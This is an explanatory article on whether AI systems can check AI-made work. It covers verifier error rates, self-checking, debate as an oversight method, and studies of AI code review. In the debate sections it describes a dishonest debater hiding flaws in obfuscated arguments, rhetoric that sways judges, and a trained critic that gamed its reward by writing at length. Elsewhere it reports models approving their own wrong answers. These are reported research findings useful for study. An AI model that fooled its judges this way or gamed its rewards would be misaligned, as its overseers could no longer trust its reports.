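# Can AI Check the Work That AI Produces?

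## What does it mean to verify AI-made work, and why hand the job to AI?

Verifying AI-made work means finding out whether something an AI system has produced is correct before anyone relies on it. These systems are mostly large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and now write computer code, mathematical proofs, research reports and analyses. Most of their output looks right, including much of the output that is wrong. People used to do the checking, as when an engineer read a colleague's code or a referee read a submitted paper. Organisations increasingly give this job to AI as well, sometimes to the same model that did the work.

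### The parts of a check

An *artefact* is a finished piece of work that can be right or wrong. The *generator* is the model that produces it, and the *verifier* is whatever accepts or rejects it, whether a model, a program, a measurement or a person. *Ground truth* is whether the artefact is correct, as determined by something other than a model's opinion.

Suppose a hotel's booking program calculates the length of a stay by counting the hours from midnight on the arrival date to midnight on the departure date, dividing by 24 and rounding down. On the spring weekend when the clocks go forward, a two-night stay lasts only 47 hours, so the guest pays for one night. The hotel asks a coding model for a fix, and the model changes rounding down to rounding up. The program now counts 47 hours as two nights, and still counts an ordinary 48 hours as two. But when the clocks go back in autumn, a two-night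 stay lasts 49 hours, so the guest pays for three nights. In this example, the coding model is the generator, and its patch, a small change to existing code, is the artefact. The ground truth is that the patch is wrong, even if it looks sensible.

Whether anyone finds this out depends on the kind of verifier. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language, but rounding up breaks none of them. A test suite runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it also accepts the patch if it tests the spring weekend but not the autumn one. A proof checker checks each step of a formal mathematical proof, in this case a proof that the program returns the right number of nights for every pair of dates. If the specification (the statement of what the code must do) counts nights by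 the calendar, no such proof exists for this patch.

Other verifiers use more than the code. Measurement, here comparing bills with the nights guests stayed, would expose the fault in autumn, after some guests had overpaid. A source document, such as the official rules on clock changes, would show that one day a year lasts 25 hours; for a written report, the equivalent is the page it cites. An expert who has dealt with clock changes before would probably ask about autumn straight away. A *model judge*, a language model used as a verifier, reads the complaint and the patch and gives an opinion.

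Every verifier on that list except the model judge is an *external check*, meaning its verdict depends on something outside the models. External checks can still be wrong, as the compiler and the thin test suite both are about the hotel's patch, but they have the advantage that their errors have different causes from the model's. The suite lacks an autumn test because an engineer forgot to write one, which has nothing to do with why the model forgot autumn (unless the model also wrote the tests). A model judge can also use an external check by running the code. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, advises users of its coding agent Claude Code to supply a check the agent can run, such as a test suite or a screenshot to compare, because the agent otherwise stops when the work looks done.

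Ground truth is easier to define than to establish. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) labelled 90 AI-written patches for Django, a framework for building websites, as right or wrong by running two sets of tests. They then rechecked the labels against written rules and changed eleven of them. Eight "wrong" patches were acceptable, mostly because a test required a detail that wasn't in the original request, and three "correct" ones failed on an input that the tests didn't cover. Even this recheck relied on language models to apply the rules before the researchers decided on the changes.

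### How far the judge stands from the generator

The model that checks a piece of work can be more or less separate from the model that produced it. In the *same conversation*, the user asks the model to review what it has just written, and it can still see its earlier instructions and reasoning, such as a decision to round a number up. In a *fresh conversation*, the same model starts without that history. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) defines a strict version of this, in which the new session receives only the work and a standard review prompt, and a looser version that also includes the original request. Reviews in the same conversation and in a fresh one both count as *self-checking*, because the model is the same. Another model from the *same family*, such as a larger one from the same developer, is more separate, and a model from a *different developer* is more separate still.

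Companies that sell coding agents have chosen different points on this scale. Anthropic recommends a reviewer in a fresh context that sees the change and the criteria but not the reasoning behind them. At OpenAI, an AI reviewer examines every internal *pull request*, a proposed change that awaits approval before it joins the shared code, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), a talk on the company's practice. The reviewer and the generator are the same model, Codex. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's public code, offers a feature that has OpenAI's GPT-5.4 review the plans and code of Anthropic's Claude models. GitHub's reason is that a model checking its own work brings "the same blind spots" to it.

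A blank conversation removes what the generator wrote down, but not what the model learned in training. If a model tends to overlook that clocks go back as well as forward, it may do so in both conversations. Song's own test, in which Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 artefacts with 150 planted errors, gives modest support to using a blank conversation. A review in a fresh session did better than a second review in the original conversation, but had no statistically reliable advantage over a single review there.

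*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) counts the raw version of a Llama model and its further-trained version as two families, so some of its "cross-family" pairs are two models from the same developer.

### Two kinds of error, and what they do to a thousand patches

A verifier's *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong artefacts that it accepts, and its *false rejection rate* is the share of correct artefacts that it rejects. Making the verifier stricter lowers the first rate but raises the second. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

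Suppose a generator writes 1,000 patches, of which 200 are wrong, and a verifier accepts 30% of the wrong patches and rejects 10% of the correct ones. It then accepts 60 wrong patches and 720 correct ones, so the share of wrong patches falls from 20% to 7.7% (60 of 780). The verifier also rejects 220 patches, and someone has to spend time finding out that 80 of them were correct.

The 7.7% belongs to the verifier and the incoming patches together. If *w* is the share of patches that are wrong on arrival, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, the share of wrong patches among those accepted is

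*wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)).

With the same verifier throughout, the result moves a long way:

| Wrong patches among 1,000 | Accepted in all | Wrong among the accepted | Share wrong after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 870 | 15 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 780 | 60 | 7.7% |
| 500 | 600 | 150 | 25% |
| 800 | 420 | 240 | 57% |

The verifier's effect on the odds stays fixed. This verifier accepts wrong patches a third as often as correct ones (30% against 90%), so its acceptance cuts the odds that a patch is wrong to a third, from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 12 in the original example. If a team moves its reviewer from careful work to hard, unfamiliar work, more faults will get through, even though the reviewer's two error rates have not changed.

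One wrong patch in five is a realistic figure. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives AI agents real software problems and grades their patches with tests. Shen and colleagues found that a stricter set of tests rejected 2,682 (18.6%) of 14,446 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. Some of the stricter tests require more than the problem did, so the true share is probably lower. The 30% false acceptance rate may be too low, because in their experiment with three Claude models, every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. Shen develops a tool for AI code review, but this result is unlikely to help sell such a tool.

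### Why the checking goes to AI

In a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 45% named the capacity to review code as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents* (Kerner, 2026) reported the results in November. The survey reached 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and has a commercial interest in the finding that review is a bottleneck, so the figures need support from sources without that interest.

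These figures need to be read alongside the other answers, in which 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it joins the codebase. But 58% said they understand the intent of a change without understanding every detail, and 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. When an AI review tool flags a problem, 74% always or usually have a person verify it. This catches false rejections but not false acceptances, which are wrong patches that the tool failed to flag.

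Better evidence on the workload comes from a single mid-sized software firm, whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there. The firm supplied the data and took no part in the analysis. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

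The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure is coarse and would miss an error that makes hotel bills wrong only in autumn. The firm was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on tools, so its numbers are probably near the top of the range.

Growth in output does not always last. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 public software projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, up to March 2025. The projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months, while warnings from automatic code analysis stayed about 30% higher. Models were far weaker then, and the company data from 2026 show no such decline.

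People hand the checking to AI mainly because there is so much work to check, and the low price makes this easy. Shen and colleagues ran 270 reviews with Claude Opus 5.5 for $23.30, or less than nine cents each, which is less than any engineer would charge to read a patch. The same reasons apply in academic publishing. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) report in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* that a 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received more than 23,000 papers, and that AI systems produced reviews within a day.

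Safety is another reason to have AI check AI-made work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the written companion to the OpenAI talk, argues that nobody can assume a code-generating system is trustworthy, and that the volume of code soon exceeds what people can thoroughly oversee. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI could both write and review code with little or no human supervision. It concludes that human reviewers are still necessary, although the best AI reviewer tested found 71.9% of known bugs in public code.

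Handing the checking to AI may not reduce the work for people. Xu and colleagues studied public projects after GitHub introduced its Copilot Reviewer in February 2025. Pull requests from human contributors went through faster. But projects also received more pull requests, at first from people and then persistently from automated accounts. Changes from the automated accounts took longer to review, and the maintainers who make the final decisions ended up with more work. Most of those accounts followed fixed rules and used no language model, so the result is only indirect evidence about AI-written patches. Still, it suggests that making review easier leads to more submissions.

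### When a verdict carries information

Practitioners disagree about the role of human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices (2026)*, a study at a large multinational company, describes one camp that thinks human review holds back the productivity gains promised from AI, and another that wants people accountable at every step. Much of this dispute depends on how far a model's approval can be trusted.

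Suppose a judge checks the same 1,000 patches and makes its mistakes on exactly the 200 that the generator got wrong. It accepts those 200 because it misjudges them, and it accepts the other 800 because it judges them correctly. One patch in five is still wrong after the check. A judge that fails on different patches may be no better. If it accepts 90% of the wrong patches and 90% of the correct ones, it passes 900, of which 180, again one in five, are wrong. So the judge needs to fail on different patches from the generator, but that isn't enough. Its approval is evidence that a patch is correct only if it accepts wrong patches less often than correct ones.

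It must also do so on the wrong patches that this particular generator writes. A judge might catch most human mistakes but still approve the rounding fix because it learned the same habits as the model that wrote it. Lu and colleagues therefore tested pairs of models and measured *verifier gain*, the share of correct answers among those the judge accepts minus the share correct among all answers. In the 1,000-patch example, it is 92.3% minus 80%, or 12.3 percentage points. Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, the gain was smaller when the generator and judge were more alike, and smallest when a model checked itself. The models were openly available ones from 2025 or earlier, far behind current ones, so the sizes of the gains may no longer hold.

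However strong the models are, a model verifier adds information only if it fails on different items from the generator. Any proposal to have AI check AI therefore depends on how often the two fail on different items.

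## Is checking work easier than producing it?

A verifier has a good chance of catching errors the generator missed if checking the work is easier than producing it. Someone who wants to write 8,633 as the product of two smaller whole numbers can try dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5, and will succeed on the 24th attempt, with 89. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the number. For a 600-digit number, a computer can still do the multiplication almost instantly, but finding the factors is so hard that much of the world's encryption has relied on that difficulty.

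### Short proofs, and answers that have none

In computer science, *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. One example is whether 8,633 has a factor between 2 and 90, and the proof is 89. Another is whether a school can fit its exams into ten days without a clash, and the proof is a timetable. Most researchers believe that some of these problems take far longer to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it.

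The definition of NP requires short proofs only for "yes" answers. A timetable proves that ten days are enough, but there may be no short proof that ten days are too few. Code review has a similar asymmetry. A reviewer who thinks the hotel's rounding patch is wrong can name a weekend in autumn as a test case and check the objection by running the program once, but no single run can show that the patch is right. So the comparison with NP gives more reason to trust a model's objection, when a failing input comes with it, than to trust its approval.

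### A random test for a large calculation

Some answers take little computation to check, even without a proof attached. Suppose a program multiplies two square tables of numbers (matrices), A and B, each with *n* rows, and returns a third, C. Repeating the multiplication by the ordinary method takes about *n*³ steps. The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster test. It multiplies a column *r* of random zeros and ones by B and then by A, separately multiplies *r* by C, and compares A(B*r*) with C*r*. If C is right, the two always agree. A round takes about 3*n*² steps, so for tables with 1,000 rows it needs 3 million steps, while the full multiplication needs a billion.

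The test can miss an error. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program's answer, C, has 51 in place of 50. With *r* = (0, 1), A(B*r*) is (22, 50) and C*r* is (22, 51), which exposes the error. With *r* = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), because the zero in *r* multiplies the column containing the error. Of the four possible choices of *r*, two expose the error and two miss it.

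If the product is wrong, at least one entry of AB − C is not zero. Whatever the other digits of *r* are, at most one of the two possible values of the digit that multiplies this entry can make that row of (AB − C)*r* zero. Each round therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, and 20 rounds all miss it with probability at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million.

The bound on the chance of accepting a wrong product halves with each round only because every round draws a fresh *r*. Twenty rounds with the same *r* give no more assurance than one, and a program given *r* in advance could return a wrong C that passes every time. With fresh draws, the bound holds for any wrong product, even one designed to pass, because the randomness comes from the verifier's draws. Twenty calls to the same model judge have no such guarantee, because whatever the model failed to learn affects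 every call.

### Questioning a more powerful program

Blum and Kannan (1989) made this kind of test a general aim in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. Proving that a program is correct on every input is hard, and a user often needs to know only whether the answer it just gave is right. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, gives the example of a program that decides whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points. If the program answers "identical" and supplies the renaming, anyone can check the renaming link by link.

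The answer "different" has no obvious proof of this sort, but a verifier can still test it. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the names of the points in that network, and asks the program whether the result matches G. If the networks differ, a correct program can always tell which one was chosen. If they are identical, the program can only guess, so each new toss has a 1/2 chance of exposing its false claim that they differ.

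This exchange is an *interactive proof*, in which a weak verifier questions a prover that may be far more capable and may be lying. Complexity theorists later showed that interactive proofs can settle every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more. Interactive proofs are the best theoretical reason to think that people, or weaker models, could check the work of much stronger ones. But an interactive proof requires an exact claim and a verifier that does its own small part without mistakes.

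### Debate as a version for ordinary language

Most work that people want from language models doesn't come with an exact claim to check. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way to make such work easier to check than to produce. Two models argue for opposite answers and attack each other's reasoning, and a judge who could not have solved the problem picks the winner.

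*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how two models might debate a pull request. One model writes the code, and the other claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces through the function to defend it. The second disputes one step, a call to a software library. When the first cites the library's documentation, the second replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version number, an external check that takes a minute, and doesn't need to read the rest of the code.

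If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE this way. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the number of bits of the debate the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling that size adds at most a fixed number of bits.

Perfect play is a strong assumption because it gives the debaters unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to find. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The dishonest debater says the number has no prime factors because it has none below some value X and none above X. The honest debater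 can prove the number is not prime, so at least one of the two claims is false. But anyone who could reliably say which, for any X, could use the answers to find a factor.

The judge is left with a long argument that one debater says is probably sound and the other says must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge would see the same thing if the argument were honest and the attack on it dishonest. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA case would fool a judge in practice, since factoring is well known to be hard, but their physics arguments had no such clue. Debate relies on an opponent to find the flaw, which can be as hard as solving the original problem.

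*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a design that requires only a realistic amount of computing from both sides. One model sets out a computation step by step, a cross-examiner stops it at a disputed claim, and the judge rules on that claim alone. The drawback, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, is that the first model must write out its whole argument in a form that people can judge. For code, that means documentation complete enough to answer every plausible objection in advance.

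Their own design avoids this by giving the second debater an easier job. The first debater, Alice, breaks her claim into parts, and the second, Bob, only has to put a probability on each. Alice must then pick a part and say whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. If neither of them can find the flaw, Bob wins, so hiding a flaw no longer helps Alice. The design lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate, because it also rejects correct arguments that no longer hold when the probabilities of their parts change slightly. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper defined this sensitivity incorrectly, and three of the authors later found and fixed the error.

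### What happens in real debates

Debate had its clearest early successes when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Part of that gain came from finding evidence, which is a different skill from checking work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed this advantage by letting the judge see everything. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract logic puzzle, the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model gave the verdict.

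The judge scored higher with the critic than with the proposer alone in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a scale that weights verdicts on right and wrong answers equally. In those pairings, the false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the false rejection rate barely changed. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critic no better at the task than the judge would add little. One critique gave almost all of the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. This fits poorly with the theory, in which debate works by narrowing a dispute over many rounds.

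People may gain more from debate than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed people and models short debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy on questions with two possible answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. People who heard a single adviser, who argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others, did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The study divided 507 participants among five experiments, so each comparison rests on about a hundred people, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. These models started far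 ahead of the people, so they had less room to improve.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) seems to conflict with the 2026 result, but its figures compare final accuracy, while the 2026 result concerns improvement. In its tests, which included beliefs about COVID-19, model judges that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for real people. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 also had much higher final accuracy than people in the 2026 study.

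Rhetoric can also sway a judge towards the wrong answer. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) had 369 people judge model-written debates over who committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a strong first impression. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it accused the true culprit or an innocent suspect. The uncertainty is wide, from 2.9 to 14.2 points, and no technique had a reliable effect on its own. The study kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so ordinary rhetoric probably has a smaller effect.

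Training a model to win debates, however, selects for whatever sways the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from the known correct answers. But in early runs the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, and the researchers had to limit its critiques to 150 words. Rebuttals helped when the researchers weakened the judge, in contrast to Elasky and colleagues' result.

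Kenton and colleagues also describe a limit that more rounds might not remove. Their judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, but a wrong step in the reasoning does not prove that the answer is wrong. After finding such a step, the judge may have to work out the answer itself, which makes checking no easier than solving.

### Measuring the gap in language models

The same question applies to any model judge, with or without a debate. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave it a formal measure, the *generation-verification gap*. For a generator *f* and a verifier *g*, it is

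gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*(*û*<sub>*g*</sub>)]) − *J*(*f*).

Here *J* is the average score of a model's answers, *û*<sub>*g*</sub> is the verifier's rating of an answer, and *w* turns that rating into a weight, such as 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". The first term is the average score after the verifier filters the answers, and the second is the average before. For answers that are either right or wrong, this is essentially the verifier gain that Lu and colleagues measured.

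Song and colleagues also define a *relative* gap, which divides the gap on each question by the room for improvement. If 40% of a model's answers to a question are right, and 60% of the answers the verifier keeps are right, the gap is 20 points out of a possible 60, or one third.

The study used 128 answers to each question from models openly available at the time, mostly with the same model as generator and verifier. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from checking their own answers. With the more stable ways of asking for a verdict, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in training. When one model checked another, the gap grew with the verifier's capability but shrank with the generator's, because a better generator's remaining mistakes were harder to spot. A fixed verifier will therefore become less useful as generators improve.

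In two sets of results for the Qwen-2 family, the type of task mattered as much as the size of the model. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Model size (parameters) | Trivia: right before checking | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: right before checking | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

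On small sudoku puzzles with four rows, only the largest model benefited from checking, and its accuracy roughly tripled. A person can check a finished grid by looking along its rows, columns and boxes, but a check that is easy in principle does not help a model that cannot carry it out. On trivia, even the largest model gained almost nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because a model either has learned the fact or has not.

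Current models are far stronger, so the sizes of these gaps are now mainly of historical interest. The difference between puzzles and facts has a cause that does not depend on when the models were tested, although later work has complicated the result for facts.

### Where checking stops being easier

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained small models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed as they saw the fact more often. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern on real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could neither recognise nor produce the least-reported facts, could only recognise somewhat more widely reported ones, and could do both for the most widely reported.

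Models are better at checking half-learned facts than at producing them, but this may not help a model review its own work, because it has already found its own wrong answers plausible. Davidson and colleagues supplied the correct and incorrect answers, whereas the models in the 2024 trivia test rated answers they had written themselves. Checking can also miss outdated facts. When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact in the training data, the models gave the new answer when asked for it, but accepted both the new and the old when asked to check. Looking the fact up would catch the old answer, but that check would rely on the source rather than on the model's own knowledge.

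Checking is no easier than producing in perception tasks either. To check that a photograph shows 14 birds, a model has to count the birds, and to check a reading of a medical scan, it has to read the scan.

Errors can build up in long pieces of work because language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, shows that a reliable checker can slow this build-up by inspecting the unfinished text at intervals and repairing mistakes. This works only when the mistake is visible in the part already written, as an unmatched bracket or a wrong data type in a program often is. A checker that sees only the opening of a story cannot judge whether it suits an ending that has not been written yet.

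Majumdar treats code as the favourable case, partly because tokens in code depend mostly on their near neighbours. But the measurements behind this claim cover stretches of only 32 tokens, too short to capture many of the connections in real software. For example, whether the hotel's program should round its hours depends on how it records dates, and the code for that may be in another file. A checker can wait for the finished work, but it then has to read all of it and compare distant parts, so checking saves much less effort.

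Some tasks have no agreed standard to check against. Majumdar divides the uncertainty about the right output that remains after reading the request into two parts. The first, δ<sub>r</sub>, can be removed with more information, such as a further test that settles a diagnosis or a client's clarification of a vague request. The second, δ<sub>u</sub>, arises in creative writing and open-ended advice because what counts as right depends partly on the reader, and nothing can remove it. Davidson and colleagues note that models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it, which suggests that checking may be easier than writing. But without a ground truth, we can measure only how often such a judge agrees with other judges, not its false acceptance rate.

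## Can a model find its own mistakes?

The easiest way to check a model's answer is to ask the same model whether it is right and let it revise. This is called *self-correction*, and early results, from models far weaker than today's, were poor. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues found that models without outside feedback often failed to improve their reasoning by reviewing it. A 2024 review by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues concluded that self-correction worked when a model had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running its code, but that prompting alone had rarely been enough.

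A model that reviews its own answers can make them worse, because it may change correct answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. On review, it flags 90 of the 300 wrong answers (a false acceptance rate of 70%) and 70 of the 700 correct ones (a false rejection rate of 10%). If it corrects 30 of the 90 and makes 35 of the 70 wrong, it ends with 695 right answers, five fewer than it started with.

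### Training a model to check its own work

Kamoi and colleagues noted that large-scale training might succeed where prompting had failed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, using three small Qwen2.5 models and mathematics problems with known answers. They compared the usual reward-based training, in which a model earns a reward when its final answer matches the known one, with training that rewarded only checking. In the checking-only training, the model wrote several answers to each problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong against the known answer. The model then saw one of its own answers and earned a reward for judging it correctly. Half of the answers it saw were right and half were wrong, so it could not do well by approving everything.

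The smallest model became better at judging its own answers when it was trained to check them, but not when it was trained to solve problems. All three models also judged solutions written by a different model. The figures are the share of correct verdicts.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
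| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to check solutions. Their conclusion holds for the two smaller models, but in the largest one, training to solve helped almost as much as training to check. Even the best of these verifiers was wrong about three times in ten.

More surprisingly, learning to check also taught the models to solve. Averaged over six sets of test problems, the 7-billion model got 38.4% right after training only to check and 38.9% after training only to solve, while the two smaller models did slightly better after training only to check. Training to check also led to shorter working. The 7-billion model used about a quarter as many tokens, perhaps because it spent fewer of them reviewing steps that were already sound. Alternating the two kinds of training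 gave the smallest and largest models their best averages, 22.7% and 40.3%.

The trained verdicts also helped in choosing among answers. The smallest model picked its final answer by a majority vote over many attempts. Before it was trained to check, adding its own verdicts to the vote changed almost nothing on three sets of problems and lowered accuracy on a fourth from 14.3% to 10.7%. After the training, the verdicts raised accuracy on three of the four sets, by 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points. The largest gain came from a competition with 30 questions and amounts to only one more correct answer.

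The trained model checks its own work without help, but training it to do so required thousands of problems with known answers. The experiment covered only mathematics, where such problems are plentiful, and only models of up to 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether a model trained this way could judge its own medical advice or market analysis.

### Looking twice at the same picture

Self-checking helps less in perception tasks, where checking an answer is no easier than producing it. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Verification Mirage*. Their audit, VeriMap, covers six small vision models that anyone can download and five sets of questions about medical images, such as which organ is visible, what disease it shows or which side of the body a finding is on. Each model answered the questions, then judged each of its own answers in a fresh conversation with the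 image, the question and the proposed answer. The datasets' reference answers served as the ground truth. A language model decided whether differently worded answers matched them, and a human expert agreed with it in 98 of 100 cases.

The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The study's averages imply that they also accepted about 81% of their correct ones, so their approval was only weak evidence that an answer was right. If 60% of answers are wrong before such a check, about 57% of those that pass are wrong.

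A verifier that accepts almost everything would produce the same figures even if it didn't favor its own work. To test for favoritism, Jin and colleagues took 20,394 wrong answers from all six models and had every model judge all of them without being told which model wrote each one. Their statistical analysis adjusted for some verifiers being more lenient and some models making more plausible mistakes. After these adjustments, the odds that a verifier accepted a wrong answer were still 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the answer was its own. A verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

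The researchers ran two further experiments to find the reason. First, they swapped the picture for a similar one, which should have left the models' verdicts unchanged if the models were ignoring it. Some verdicts did change, but the swap removed correct approvals almost as often as mistaken ones: 70.4% of the correct approvals and 66.4% of the mistaken ones remained. Next, they asked each model to solve the question again without seeing its earlier answer, which should have helped if that answer were misleading the verifier. In 79.0% of the cases where the earlier answer had been wrong, the new one was the same or compatible with it, and in a stricter count only about 8% of the new answers were correct.

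A fresh conversation therefore gives little protection here, because the model usually sees the same thing in the image again.

### Feedback loops, and a partial repair

Many systems use a verdict as feedback for another attempt, so a mistaken approval can do more damage than letting one error through. Jin and colleagues ran such a loop for five rounds. In each round, the model judged its current answer, then used its verdict and explanation in its next attempt. Across five datasets, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the answers that started out wrong ended up wrong and approved. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct. Overall accuracy fell from 41.2% for the first answers to 38.6%.

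The researchers then designed a check that asks a narrower question than "is this answer right?" It applies only to answers the model has already approved, and has three stages, which they call Contrast, Measure and Bind. Suppose the question is which lung has fluid around it, and the model has answered "the left":

1. **Contrast.** The model answers again in a fresh conversation without seeing its first answer, and this time it says "the right". Another call, which cannot see the image, turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as which side of the picture is whiter near the bottom of the chest.
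2. **Measure.** A fresh conversation receives the image and the neutral question, but neither answer. It records that the right-hand side of the picture is whiter.
3. **Bind.** A final call receives this record and the two answers in random order, without learning which came first. Chest X-rays normally show the patient's left lung on the right of the picture, so the record supports "the left" and the approval stands. If the record had supported "the right", the system would have withdrawn its approval.

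The second answer only identifies what to look for and does not count as a vote. The verdict depends on an observation made before the observer could know which answer it would support.

The best rival method, in which the model describes the image before it sees the proposed answer, had a false acceptance rate of about 59%. The three-stage check reduced this to 40% in one of the paper's tables and 45% in another, but it also rejected more correct answers. On the dataset with the fullest breakdown, the false acceptance rate fell from 72% with a plain check to 40% with the three-stage check, while the false rejection rate rose from 15% to 31%. Withdrawing the same number of approvals at random would have lowered the false acceptance rate only to 66%, so the method does more than make the verifier stricter. In the five-round loop, the three-stage check kept accuracy almost unchanged, at 41.3%.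 It prevented the damage from bad feedback, but the models still didn't learn to correct their answers.

Each three-stage check took about nine calls to the model. The researchers also tried spending the same number of calls on plain checks and taking a majority vote. On the cases where they could compare the two methods, the vote accepted 76% of wrong answers and the three-stage check accepted 56%.

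A smaller test suggests why a narrow question helps. Five of the models judged statements about whether a marked region was to the left or right of an image's centre, or above or below it. They were correct in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when the researchers gave them the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when the researchers gave them the other coordinate, which was accurate but irrelevant. Extra information helped only when it was relevant, and even then the models often failed to use it.

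These results come from small models on a task poorly suited to self-checking. On samples of ordinary pictures, the false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 percentage points lower. The 71% figure can't be assumed to hold for a leading model reviewing its own code or prose. But the mechanism applies more widely, because any model whose second attempt repeats its first mistake will tend to approve that mistake.

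### Inability or favouritism?

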